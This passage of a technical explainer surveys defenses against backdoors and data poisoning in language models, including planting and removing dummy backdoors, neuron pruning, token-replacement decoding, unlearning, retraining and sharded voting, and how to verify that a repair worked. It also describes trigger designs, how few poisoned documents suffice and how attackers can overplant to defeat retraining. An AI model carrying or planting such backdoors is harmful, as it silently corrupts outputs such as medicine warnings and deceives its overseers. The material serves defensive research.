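| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

Kim and Lee suspect that with six triggers the model learned the overly broad rule that anything odd in the input calls for a special response. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't tell that six is too many, so this sensitivity to the number of triggers is a serious weakness.

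Random words worked against abuse and refusal in Kim and Lee's experiments, while Iwahana and colleagues found that an insult backdoor was a poor substitute for a harmful-answer backdoor. The two results may be compatible, because Kim and Lee's attacks and repair data both applied to general instructions.

### Eight backdoors in six models

A study by researchers at Inria and Thales gives the closest view of which backdoors disappear together. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, worked with two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, from 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used eight backdoors of four kinds:

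- switching the output to French or to German
- continuing with a positive or a negative description
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing everything in capitals or everything in lower case

Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. Bouger and colleagues planted all eight backdoors together in Qwen and Llama by continuing pre-training for 50 steps of 1,024 examples each. Each backdoor appeared in 1% of the examples, or about 500. Gaperon's developers had already planted the two language backdoors during its original pre-training, so the researchers added only the other six to that model.

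They then overwrote one backdoor at a time by training on ordinary text that had the trigger inserted but continued normally. Each removal took 20 steps and used about 200 triggered examples, again 1% of the data. A control run of 20 steps on the same kind of text without any trigger left the attack success rates unchanged, so any loss of the other backdoors in the removal runs came from the triggered examples and not from forgetting during clean training.

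On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the letter-case backdoors. Removing language backdoors also suppressed the letter-case ones. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. The backdoors triggered by fixed sentences were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their average ASR stayed near 100% after other kinds of backdoor were removed, and the effect of removing one of the two sentence backdoors on the other depended on which was removed. Across the removal runs, this model's scores on three general benchmarks changed by at most one point.

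Gaperon provides a more realistic test, because its language backdoors came from a different stage of training. Removing the French backdoor also removed the German one, and vice versa. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had planted later, reduced the ASR of both language backdoors. This is some evidence that a defender could weaken a backdoor from pre-training by planting another in the finished model and then removing the planted one.

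Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing what each removal changes inside the model. For removal $i$, let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average distance between the activations before and after it, measured for one attention head or MLP $\ell$ at the last token of the input. The difference between two removals is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

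The study of the French backdoor used inputs with the French trigger and took the direct removal of that backdoor as the reference. Under other removals, the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply, but only once their CASD from this reference was small enough. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was 0.91 for this backdoor and averaged 0.93 over all eight backdoors in the same model. However, a defender can't use CASD to choose a repair, because the reference requires the unknown trigger and a successful removal.

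The shared form of the triggers may also explain part of the result. A model that learns to ignore three rare words in one place may ignore three other rare words too. When Bouger and colleagues changed the trigger for positive text to ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one. They note that this pair had shown only weak transfer before the change. Transfer also grew with the learning rate and the share of triggered examples, so the amount measured after 20 steps with 1% triggered examples is not an upper limit.

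### Which dummy to choose for a token-level fault

A fixed inserted phrase, such as a brand name or a fake API key, resembles "MY NAME IS BOB". The study suggests that removing unrelated backdoors would leave it in place. A defender who suspects an inserted phrase should therefore plant and remove other inserted phrases, but even that may not be enough, because the results differed between the two names.

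Dropping a "not" is more like changing the letter case, because the output still depends on the input and keeps nearly all the correct words. The case backdoors were among the easiest to remove indirectly, so this one may be too. But letter case and language affect every token from the trigger onward, so the model presumably changes how it writes as soon as it reads the trigger, which is where CASD measures activity. A model that drops one "not" might show normal activity there and differ only when it reaches the word after "Do".

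Repair is also harder when the trigger is a real drug name, because the model can't ignore the name of the drug it is writing about, as it safely could with three rare words that have no place in the text. The best dummy backdoor is probably one that causes the same fault in the same kind of sentence and is triggered by the name of a real but unrelated drug.

### Removing suspect parts

BD-VAX, a 2026 method by Li and Kim, also starts from backdoors that the defender makes, but plants them in copies of the model. According to Iwahana and colleagues, it looks for MLP channels whose weights change in a consistent direction across several synthetic backdoors, suppresses those channels, and then fine-tunes the model.

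Suppose three synthetic backdoors change two weights of one channel by (2, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 2). The changes add up to (7, 4), which has a length of 8.1, nearly the 8.2 that three perfectly aligned changes of these lengths would give. If another channel changes by (2, 1), (-1, 2) and (-1, -3), the sum is zero, so those changes probably have more to do with the particular examples than with backdoors in general. (The numbers are invented, and BD-VAX may measure agreement differently.)

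In the NEEDLE comparison, BD-VAX left between 0% and 96.5% of a backdoor in place, possibly because its synthetic backdoors did not resemble all the real ones. Results for a related method, ProtoPurify, support this explanation. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports that ProtoPurify removed backdoors more effectively when its pool of simulated backdoors reflected the expected attack or the model's intended task.

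Critical neuron pruning, published in July 2026 in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, first searches for a working trigger. The search starts from three exclamation marks and changes one token at a time to make the model respond to harmful requests as it responds to harmless ones. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish, but they set off the backdoors about as often as the original triggers.

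The method then compares each neuron's average activation with the found triggers, $a_t$, to its average on ordinary prompts, $a_n$. When both are positive, it selects the neuron if

$$a_t - a_n > \eta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{a_t - a_n}{a_n} > \lambda$$

With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, the method selects a neuron whose activation rises from 2 to 3.5, but not one whose activation rises from 6 to 7.2, because that is an increase of only 20%. In two of the three MLP matrices, it also selects neurons whose activation changes sign, if the change is large enough. It then multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small damping factor.

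This affected about 0.1% of the neurons. Across five models and four attacks, the average ASR with the original triggers fell from 65.2% to 2.5%, while the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The method also reduced the ASR on a 70-billion-parameter model from 57% to 7%. Fine-tuning on safety data worked about as well on both Qwen models, with ASRs of 1% and 3%, but left more than half of the attacks working on both Llama models.

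The search kept a string only if it reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a defender without the trigger wouldn't know. The list of settings gives the damping factor as 0.01, but the text recommends 0.1 because much lower values badly damaged the models' ordinary abilities. With a damping factor of 1, which changes no weights, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was over 80%.

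All of these backdoors turned refusals into harmful answers, so the search had a clear goal. To find a backdoor that drops "not", the defender would have to search for strings that make the model omit negations, and many harmless strings might do that by changing what the sentence means. If the search found the drug name that triggers the backdoor, damping the neurons that respond to it could make the model confuse the drug with others, which is also a risk of NEEDLE's edit.

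### Replacing suspect tokens during decoding

A defender with a trusted reference model can check each token as the suspect model generates it, without changing its weights. *CleanGen* (2024) does this because a backdoored model assigns high probabilities to the tokens the attacker wants. When the suspect model assigns a token a far higher probability than the reference model does, CleanGen replaces it with the reference model's choice.

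Let $p$ be the suspect model's probability for the token it has chosen and $q$ the reference model's probability for the same token. One simple rule is to replace the token when

$$\frac{p}{q} \geq k$$

In the medicine label example, the suspect model gives "take" a probability of 0.92 after "Do", and a clean reference model gives it 0.01, a ratio of 92. With a threshold $k$ of 20, the software rejects "take" and writes the reference model's choice, "not". The suspect model then continues from "Do not" and most likely finishes the line correctly. For "Do take with food", both models should give "take" a high probability, so the ratio stays near 1 and the software keeps the word.

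The table applies the same rule to the other illustrative faults from earlier sections and to one correct word.

| Case | Token | Suspect model | Reference | Ratio | Replaced at $k = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped "not" | "take" | 0.92 | 0.01 | 92 | Yes |
| Inserted word | "extra" | 0.92 | 0.0005 | 1,840 | Yes |
| Replaced word | "above" | 0.85 | 0.005 | 170 | Yes |
| Early end | end marker | 0.96 | 0.02 | 48 | Yes |
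| Overlong summary | anything but the end marker | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.8 | No |
| Correct technical term | the term | 0.90 | 0.03 | 30 | Yes, wrongly |

The ratio can never exceed $1/q$, so a threshold of 20 can only catch tokens to which the reference gives a probability of at most 5%. The rule therefore misses the overlong summary, because another sentence is always plausible. It can also wrongly flag correct tokens, as in the last row. If the suspect model is more accurate about medicines than the reference, the rule may replace a correct term with a vaguer or wrong one. A higher threshold reduces these errors but misses weaker faults.

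Running a reference model alongside the suspect one takes extra computation and memory. Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a reference with 1 billion parameters adds about an eighth to the computation needed for a suspect model with 8 billion. *CleanGen* reports low overhead, while Kim and colleagues count the extra computation and the need for a second model as drawbacks. The comparison is simplest when both models split text into the same tokens. The backdoor also stays in the weights, so the fault returns for anyone who runs the model without this software.

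The reference model can have a backdoor, as long as it is a different one. *CleanGen* reports that the method still worked when a different attack had poisoned the reference. But if both models learned the same backdoor, the ratio would be about 1. This can happen when the reference is the suspect model's base model and the poison entered during pre-training. A model from another developer is safer only if its training data didn't include the same poisoned pages.

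In the critical neuron pruning comparison, *CleanGen*'s method reduced the average attack success rate only from 65% to 38%, with results ranging from 7% on Gemma to 55% on Llama-3.1-8B. A harmful answer contains many tokens, and the reference model may find each one fairly probable. A dropped "not" is an error at a single position, so the method may work better on it than on the attacks used to test it, provided that the reference model assigns the negation a high probability.

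### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable. Even so, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), a later paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding out whether there is one. The guarantee depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control.

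A simple case shows the idea. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, and the correct answer $f(x)$ is 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1. Writing $\oplus$ for addition without carrying, every string $r$ satisfies

$$f(x) = f(x \oplus r) \oplus f(r)$$

Let $h$ be a model that agrees with $f$ except on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, which the attacker has chosen. To compute $f(x)$, the defender picks $r$ uniformly at random and computes $h(x \oplus r) \oplus h(r)$. Each of the two inputs is uniformly random on its own, so the chance that $h$ is wrong on at least one of them is at most $2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the result is correct at least 98% of the time, even when $x$ contains the trigger. A majority vote over three independent choices of $r$ reduces the error to at most about 0.1%.

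Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a defender can repair a model in two cases. When the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function (roughly, one dominated by a limited number of odd-or-even rules like the one above), the defender can build a clean replacement for the whole model. When the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers, the defender can correct the answer to one input at a time, which takes less computation. Both methods require only running the model, not access to its weights.

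Translation and summarisation don't belong to either group, and adding random numbers to a leaflet would produce nonsense. But some text tasks have a weaker regularity that a defender could use in a similar way. For example, the translation of a warning should hardly depend on which drug it is about, apart from the name itself. Software could replace the drug's name with a random one from a list of 1,000, translate the leaflet, and put the original name back. If ten of those names triggered the fault, each translation would have a 1% chance of losing the warning's "not", whichever drug the leaflet was about. A majority vote over three such translations would reduce that to about 0.03%, and the defender wouldn't need to know which ten names triggered the fault. This method has no proof behind it, and it wouldn't work against a trigger such as length or style, which stays the same when the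 name changes.

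## Removing known poisoned examples: unlearning and retraining

A defender who has found some of the poisoned examples can use unlearning or retraining to remove their effect. Unlearning changes the existing model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never trained on those examples. Retraining deletes the examples and trains a new model on the rest of the data. Retraining is more reliable if the defender has found all the poisoned examples, but it fails if enough of them remain in the data.

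How much training the developer has to repeat depends mostly on which stage used the poisoned data. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can go back to the base model and repeat only the fine-tuning, which may take minutes or hours. If it was in the pre-training data, the developer has to repeat most of the pre-training, unless they still have a checkpoint from before the first poisoned document.

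### Raising the loss on bad examples

Ordinary training lowers the loss on every example. Gradient ascent, the simplest kind of unlearning, raises it on the bad ones. To protect the model's other abilities, the defender usually keeps lowering the loss on good examples at the same time. The combined objective to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{good}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{bad}}(\theta)$$

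where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the unlearning.

The bad-example term has no natural stopping point, because $-\ln p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The push also gets stronger as $p$ falls, whereas ordinary training slows down as the model improves. In the medicine label example, the poisoned model gives "take" a probability of 0.92 after "Do", so gradient ascent at first pushes its logit down with a strength of 0.08. Once the probability has fallen to 0.01, the strength is 0.99.

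This can damage fluency, because most of the tokens in a poisoned example with a token-level fault are correct. Raising the loss on the whole line "Do take with alcohol" also makes "with" less likely after "Do take", although the model needs it for "Do take with food". Suppose "with" appears in $n_b$ bad examples and $n_g$ good ones, in contexts that the model can't tell apart. If both losses are sums over examples, the part of the objective that depends on its probability $p$ is

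$$-(n_g - \lambda n_b)\ln p$$

If $n_g$ is larger than $\lambda n_b$, the model keeps the word. If it is smaller, the objective keeps falling as $p$ goes to zero. With $n_b = 250$ bad lines, $n_g = 100$ good lines and $\lambda = 1$, the repaired model would stop writing "with" in this position and write something odd instead.

A defender can reduce the damage by lowering $\lambda$, stopping early, or computing the bad loss only at the faulty token. Lowering the logit of "take" by 7 would bring the probability of "not" back to 0.98, but lowering it much further would make the model avoid "take" where it belongs. Overwriting, which means correcting the poisoned outputs and training on the corrected pairs, may be simpler. Its loss does have a minimum, and it teaches the model what to write as well as what to avoid. Neither of the language-model studies below tests overwriting.

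### Results on language models

In an early test, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) evaluated eight unlearning methods under favorable conditions, with the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing time of the original training. Their language model was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews to complete a sentence about the reviewer's opinion. They poisoned 375 of the reviews (1.5%) to create a backdoor that made the model give the attacker's answer when a review contained a certain word. They tried six of the methods on this backdoor, including gradient ascent alone and combined with training on good data, and none removed it.

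Some repairs also damaged the model. Adding random noise to the updates during further training lowered the language models' accuracy by about 10%. Another method resets the last few layers and retrains them. It worked fairly well against a different kind of poison when GPT-2 only had to choose a label, but it failed against the backdoor when the model had to write the answer. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that resetting the layers badly damaged the model's ability to generate text.

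They offer two explanations for the failures. Poisoned examples may move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing the change takes more updates than the computing budget allows. The poison may also move the weights in directions that clean examples don't affect, as with the trigger's weight $v$ in the toy model of clean fine-tuning. They tested both ideas only on linear and logistic regression models, so the evidence for large language models is indirect.

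A newer study, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026), got much better results on summarisation. It tested nine models on six datasets, with 5,000 to 30,000 fine-tuning examples. The poisoned summaries reversed the article's sentiment, added toxic language, introduced a social bias, or changed a single fact such as a name or number. Changing one fact is close to a token-level fault, but the attacks were not backdoors because they used no trigger.

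Thota and Nilizadeh had to find the poisoned examples first. They took the 20% of training examples with the largest influence scores, then flagged those that failed an automatic check, such as a test of whether the summary agrees with its source. With 10% of the data poisoned, they report recalls of 84% to 94%. The top 20% contained only 71% to 86% of the poisoned examples, so these recalls can't be shares of the total. If they are shares of the poisoned examples within the top 20%, the method found roughly 60% to 80% of all the poisoned examples.

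They then applied gradient ascent to the flagged examples for at most 50 steps, at a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate. Every ten steps they checked ROUGE on 500 clean examples, and returned to the previous checkpoint if the score fell below 95% of its original value. This removed 85.3% of the poisoned behaviour on average, and 85.6% for changed facts.

The poison had also made the models copy more sentences from the source, and unlearning mostly reversed this. ROUGE fell by only 0.004, but it would fall by about that much if one summary in ten lost one word in 25, so the small fall doesn't rule out new token-level faults caused by the repair.

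Retraining without the flagged examples scored exactly 100% for every kind of poison, which is surprising if 20% to 40% of the poison was still in the data. Thota and Nilizadeh describe retraining as the upper bound, so the figure may be a reference value rather than a measurement. Retraining took 18 minutes and gradient ascent took 14, and both need the influence scores first. With a difference of only four minutes, retraining looks like the better choice. But for the larger models, retraining took several hours, while each round of unlearning took about eight minutes.

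In a harder case, the attacker spread the poison evenly across high, medium and low influence scores. Recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, but recovery fell only from 90.5% to 89.2%. (The paper's introduction gives a lower range, 78% to 82%, for recovery under such attacks.) The smaller drop in recovery suggests that unlearning some poisoned examples can also weaken what the model learned from similar ones that the defender missed.

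### Older results on image classifiers

Most research on removing known poisoned examples studies image classifiers, which output a single label. It can't show whether a method keeps a text model fluent, but it includes useful experiments in which only some of the poisoned examples have been identified.

Gradient ascent could also ruin these models. In one attack that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, the poison lowered a classifier's overall accuracy to between 70% and 82%. Further training on clean images brought it back to about 87%. Gradient ascent, with or without training on clean images, reduced it to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes.

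In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) varied how many of the poisoned images the defender knew about, from one to all of them. They counted a triggered image as healed only if the repaired model gave it the correct label. Across these cases, retraining without the known examples healed an average of only 40.68% of triggered images.

An existing method called Selective Synaptic Dampening healed 83.41%. It shrinks weights that matter much more to the known poison than to the data as a whole. Let $I_{\text{bad}}$ and $I_{\text{all}}$ be a weight's importance to each. If $I_{\text{bad}} > \alpha I_{\text{all}}$, the method multiplies the weight by

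$$\min\left(\kappa\,\frac{I_{\text{all}}}{I_{\text{bad}}},\ 1\right)$$

where $\alpha$ decides which weights to change and $\kappa$ how much to shrink them. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\kappa = 1$, a weight with an importance of 0.6 to the poison and 0.02 overall keeps only a thirtieth of its value (the numbers are invented).

This method can work with an incomplete list because it never trains on the remaining data, so the model can't relearn the trigger from undiscovered poison. Schoepf and colleagues made the importance estimates less sensitive to extreme values and added a search for suitable settings. Their version healed 93.72% and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

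Which poisoned examples the defender finds can matter more than how many. Li and colleagues' method, Δ-Influence, identified between 19.4% and 100% of the poison, depending on the attack and dataset. After retraining without the flagged images, every attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. The 19.4% figure came from an attack on one chosen image that used 500 altered training images. Removing the roughly 97 that Δ-Influence found ended the attack, while removing the other 403 instead left it fully effective. But when the trigger was a faint pattern across the whole image, retraining worked only if the defender removed nearly all the poison.

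The lists of flagged images also contained many clean ones. In the test with the 97 altered images, only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisoned, so the list held about 2,800 clean ones. Losing them did little harm when the model was retrained. Unlearning by gradient ascent or by shrinking weights reduced the model's accuracy considerably, because the model also unlearned the clean images. A long, inaccurate list is therefore a reason to retrain. Unlearning may work better when the list is short and accurate but incomplete.

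*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) is a larger comparison of 23 unlearning methods, again on image classifiers and with all the poison identified. The methods removed the effects of some types of poisoning much more completely than others, and methods that had won competitions were inconsistent across tasks. Success against one attack is therefore not a good reason to choose a method for a different one.

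### Why finding half the poison may not be enough

Retraining can fail when the defender has found only some of the poisoned examples, because the number that remain matters more than their share of the data. In Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. If an attacker inserted 600 documents and the defender finds and removes half, the remaining 300 can create the same backdoor in the retrained model.

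If $N$ is the number planted and $m$ the number that is enough, the defender has to find more than a share

$$1 - \frac{m}{N}$$

of them. With $m = 250$, that is 58% of 600, 87.5% of 2,000 and 95% of 5,000. An attacker can therefore make retraining much harder by planting more than the attack needs. The defender doesn't know $N$ or $m$, and $m$ can be far lower than 250, as it was for rare phrases in translation.

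Correcting the poisoned examples may help more than deleting them. Suppose the trigger appears nowhere else in the data. If the defender deletes the 300 known examples, only the 300 undetected ones still contain the trigger, and by the earlier formula for competing examples, a fully fitted model gives the faulty output a probability of 100%. If the defender corrects the known examples instead, the probability falls to 50%. Adding another 2,700 correct examples with the same trigger would lower it to 9%, but the defender would have to recognise the trigger in the examples already found. These figures are only calculations.

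### Separate models that vote on each token

A developer who has to retrain anyway can limit the effect of poison that nobody has found. The developer divides the training data into non-overlapping parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. To generate text, the software has all the models vote on the next token, adds the winner to the text, and repeats.

Splitting the data also reduces the computation needed for later removals, because a newly discovered poisoned example affects only the model trained on its shard. In Thota and Nilizadeh's comparison, SISA, which split the data into ten shards and retrained only the models for the affected shards, recovered 76.1% of the poisoned behaviour. But it took 22 minutes, longer than full retraining, possibly because most of the shards contained poison.

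Voting also lets a developer prove how much poisoning a particular output can withstand. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, make the worst-case assumption that adding or removing one example in a shard lets the attacker choose the vote of the model trained on that shard. Each example's shard must depend only on the example itself, since otherwise adding one example could rearrange all the shards.

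They define two kinds of guarantee:

- Stability means that no set of up to $k$ changes can alter the token at all.
- Validity means that no set of up to $k$ changes can produce a particular harmful token.

Suppose 100 models vote on the word after "Do" in the medicine label.

| Token | Votes | Changes needed to make it win outright |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 60 | none |
| "NOT" | 25 | 18 |
| "take" | 10 | 26 |
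| "avoid" | 5 | 28 |

Each change can take one vote from the leader and give it to a rival, which narrows the gap by two. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two highest vote counts, the winner is therefore stable against $k$ changes when

$$V_1 - V_2 \geq 2k + 1$$

The gap here is 35 votes, so "not" would still win by 43 to 42 if 17 votes changed. If the data contain no more than 17 poisoned examples, models trained without those examples would also have chosen "not".

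Stability is stricter than the defender needs, because replacing "not" with "NOT" would do no harm. Validity depends on whether "take" wins. Moving 25 votes from "not" to "take" would produce a tie at 35, which the software's rule for ties would decide. Moving 26 would make "take" win by 36 to 34.

When several tokens are ahead of the target, the attacker has to bring all of them below it. Suppose the votes are 40, 35, 20 and 5, and the target is in last place. Moving 23 votes to the target gives it 28, so the top two tokens must fall to 27 or less. That takes 13 votes from one and 8 from the other, 21 in total, so 23 changes are enough. With 22 changes the target would have 27 votes, and lowering the top two tokens to 26 would take 23 changes, one too many.

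Ghitu and Wicker call their method for finding this number Targeted Partition Aggregation. For "take", their printed formula gives the vote count at the tie, 35, instead of the number of changes. An implementation should subtract the 10 votes that "take" started with, which gives 25, the fewest changes that can produce a tie. It's unclear whether their reported validity results include this subtraction.

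The guarantee for a longer text is the lowest guarantee of any token in it. If a line's tokens are stable against 40, 17 and 30 changes, the line is stable against 17. For validity, the lowest value can be far too low. The faulty line "Do take with alcohol" starts with the correct word "Do", which wins without any changes, so the line's lowest value is zero. But the faulty line can't appear unless "take" wins after "Do", so a defender can safely use the value at that position.

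### Measured protection and its cost

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned models with 1 billion parameters to choose among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100, trained one model on each shard, and had the models vote. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to switch the vote to a different valid tool. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by splitting the data.

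Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics card raised the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel on more hardware could remove most of the delay, but not the extra computation. Training only the last three layers made the vote about six times as fast, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 changes.

The guarantees were weaker for free text. With preference data in 20 shards, the basic voting rule guaranteed stability against a single change for only about the first six tokens of an average reply, which would usually not cover a "not" in the middle of a leaflet. Guarantees against a chosen harmful reply covered more tokens, about 20 to 25 against one change and 8 to 9 against nine.

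The models can also vote on phrases of, say, five tokens. This needs fewer rounds of voting for validity, but the vote splits when models word the same meaning differently.

Ghitu and Wicker also tested real attacks in which a fixed question in the prompt made the model mention a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration. This resembles an inserted-token fault. The attacks poisoned about 10% of the preference data. The strongest attacks succeeded 40% to 48% of the time against a single model, but less than 6% of the time against 20 voting models. The largest drop was from 47.0% to 1.9%. Voting lowered the success rate in all 24 comparisons, although some attacks had barely worked on the single model.

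The proof doesn't explain these results, because with 20 models the stability rule can cover at most nine changes, and this attack poisoned far more examples. Training length also differed: the single model trained for 5,000 steps and each voting model for only 250. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the voting models learning less of everything, including the backdoor. Testing a single model trained for 250 steps would help separate the effect of shorter training from the effect of voting.

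A developer can't add this guarantee to a finished model. The proof depends on each training example affecting only one vote, but in a single model every example may have affected every weight. Making 100 copies wouldn't help, since a poisoned example that changed the original's output would change all 100 votes.

The guarantee also covers only the data the developer divided into shards. Ghitu and Wicker started all the models in each experiment from the same pre-trained base. If that base already drops "not" after a trigger, all the models may vote for "take", and the certificate would show the faulty output as highly stable.

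## Checking whether a repair worked

A repair has worked if the model makes the error no more often with the trigger than without it, still handles ordinary inputs well, and stays that way when someone later changes its weights. An ASR of zero on the original trigger covers only part of this. A fuller test has seven steps, and the first two come before the repair:

1. Write down exactly what counts as the fault.
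2. Run the model on matching inputs with and without the trigger, using inputs that the repair won't train on.
3. Run the same inputs again after the repair.
4. Try partial and reworded triggers, other positions and other kinds of text.
5. Sample several outputs per input as well as taking the likeliest one.
6. Measure ordinary quality, safety and the shift in output probabilities.
7. Repeat the main tests after later fine-tuning and after quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower precision.

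### Defining the fault

A tester who defines the fault after reading the repaired model's outputs may unintentionally choose a definition that lets the model pass. If the fault is that the model drops "not" from translations, it could be defined as any translation that permits something the source forbids. This definition accepts translations that use "unsafe" or "avoid" instead of "not", and it also catches new errors with the same effect.

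A repair can replace one fault with another. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) calls this problem "trigger shifting" in text classifiers. Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises the scores of the others, so a triggered input can end up in a different wrong class. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only the attacker's class, so it may fall to zero while triggered inputs are still misclassified. In a translation model, lowering the score of "take" could produce "Do drink with alcohol", which a search for "Do take" would miss.

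In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a repair that plants a dummy backdoor and then removes it, using agents built on Qwen3-8B. Planting the dummy alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, but in some of the other cases the original trigger set off the dummy's action. Removing the dummy then removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors. A defender who uses this repair should therefore check for the dummy's behaviour as well as the attacker's.

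A keyword rule is easy to apply but can count the wrong things. In Kim and colleagues' refusal tests, any answer containing "will not" counted as a refusal, so a helpful answer such as "this medicine will not cause drowsiness" would have counted too. A search for "not" can also miss a dropped negation, because the word may appear elsewhere in the sentence. Human readers are more reliable, provided they don't know which outputs came from triggered inputs.

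### Matching inputs and the ordinary rate

The tester runs each leaflet twice, once with the trigger drug's name and once with another drug's name. The second run gives the ordinary omission rate, which is the right standard for the repaired model. If a clean reference model is available, the tester should run it on the same leaflets, because false triggers can raise the suspect model's omission rate even when the trigger drug's name is absent.

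How often a clean model shows the faulty behavior depends on the fault. *PoisonBench* (2024) counted how often models mentioned particular names across 8,552 test cases. The counts ranged from 485 to 8,340 for poisoned models and from 0 to 36 for clean ones. Thirty mentions after a repair might therefore be normal for one name and a clear sign of failure for another. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also ran its full training pipeline without poison, and those models never produced the attacker's command in any test of attack success rate, so even a few occurrences from a repaired model would be suspicious.

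Some faults, such as the response-length backdoor, don't produce a fixed text that can be counted. In their study of this backdoor, Li and colleagues compared each model's summaries with and without the trigger, then made the same comparison in a clean model.

### Varying the trigger

A repair may teach the model to ignore the trigger only in the form the defender used. The tests should therefore include parts of the trigger and reworded versions of it, since other words can also activate a backdoor. For example, synonyms set off the response-length backdoor.

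The trigger's position in the prompt can also affect how often it works. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes the effect of position as minimal, but its results include an exception. For one attack on Llama 2, the trigger worked on 33 of 50 prompts when it came first and on only 9 of 50 when it came last. A tester who put the trigger only at the end would have underestimated the backdoor.

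*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reports that existing repairs left backdoors dormant, and that slightly altered versions of the original triggers could reactivate them. This is another reason to test trigger variants after a repair.

The tester should also vary the kind of text. If the repair used leaflets, the tests should include the same warnings in emails, web pages and patients' questions. The outputs must be long enough for the fault to appear. Bouger and colleagues put each trigger at the end of the input and generated 25 tokens, which was enough for their backdoors but could be too few to reach a negation in the third sentence of a translation.

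### What zero failures prove

If the true fault rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no faults in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $\ln 20$, which is about 2.996. With 300 tests, the limit is 1%, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time.

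| Tests with no failure | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Kim and colleagues used 200 triggered prompts per attack, so an attack success rate of 0% in their results is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Bouger and colleagues used 1,000, which lowers the limit to 0.3%.

The limit applies only to inputs like those tested. If all 300 leaflets were short and named the drug in the first line, the result doesn't show how the model handles long leaflets or ones that name the drug later. The tests also have to be independent. Testing ten small variations of each of 30 leaflets gives 300 runs, but if the fault depends on something the variations share, those runs provide little more evidence than 30 tests.

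### Sampling and probabilities

Suppose that after the repair, "not" has a probability of 0.70 after "Do" on triggered inputs, compared with 0.98 on matching inputs without the trigger (invented numbers). Software that samples tokens would drop the word about 30% of the time on triggered inputs, but a test that always takes the most likely token would show no failures. Kim and colleagues and Bouger and colleagues always took the most likely token, so their attack success rates can't include failures that appear only with sampling.

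Taking several samples per input can expose it and also reveal rare false triggers. In some tests for *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, models given prompts without the trigger produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of their outputs, but up to 1% of those prompts produced the command at least once in 32 samples. Ten samples from each of 300 leaflets don't count as 3,000 independent tests. The tester can count a leaflet as failing if any of its ten outputs is faulty, and use 300 as $n$.

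If the tester can read the probabilities, comparing them directly is quicker. Let $p$ and $q$ be the model's next-token probabilities at the same point in the output, without and with the trigger. Pinsker's inequality, which Chapagain and colleagues use to explain their method, limits the difference for any token $v$:

$$|p(v) - q(v)| \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

A KL divergence of 0.0002 after "Do" means that the trigger changes the probability of each possible next token by at most one percentage point. This also rules out a large shift to a new wrong word at that point, which counting only the original fault would miss.

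### Ordinary quality and safety

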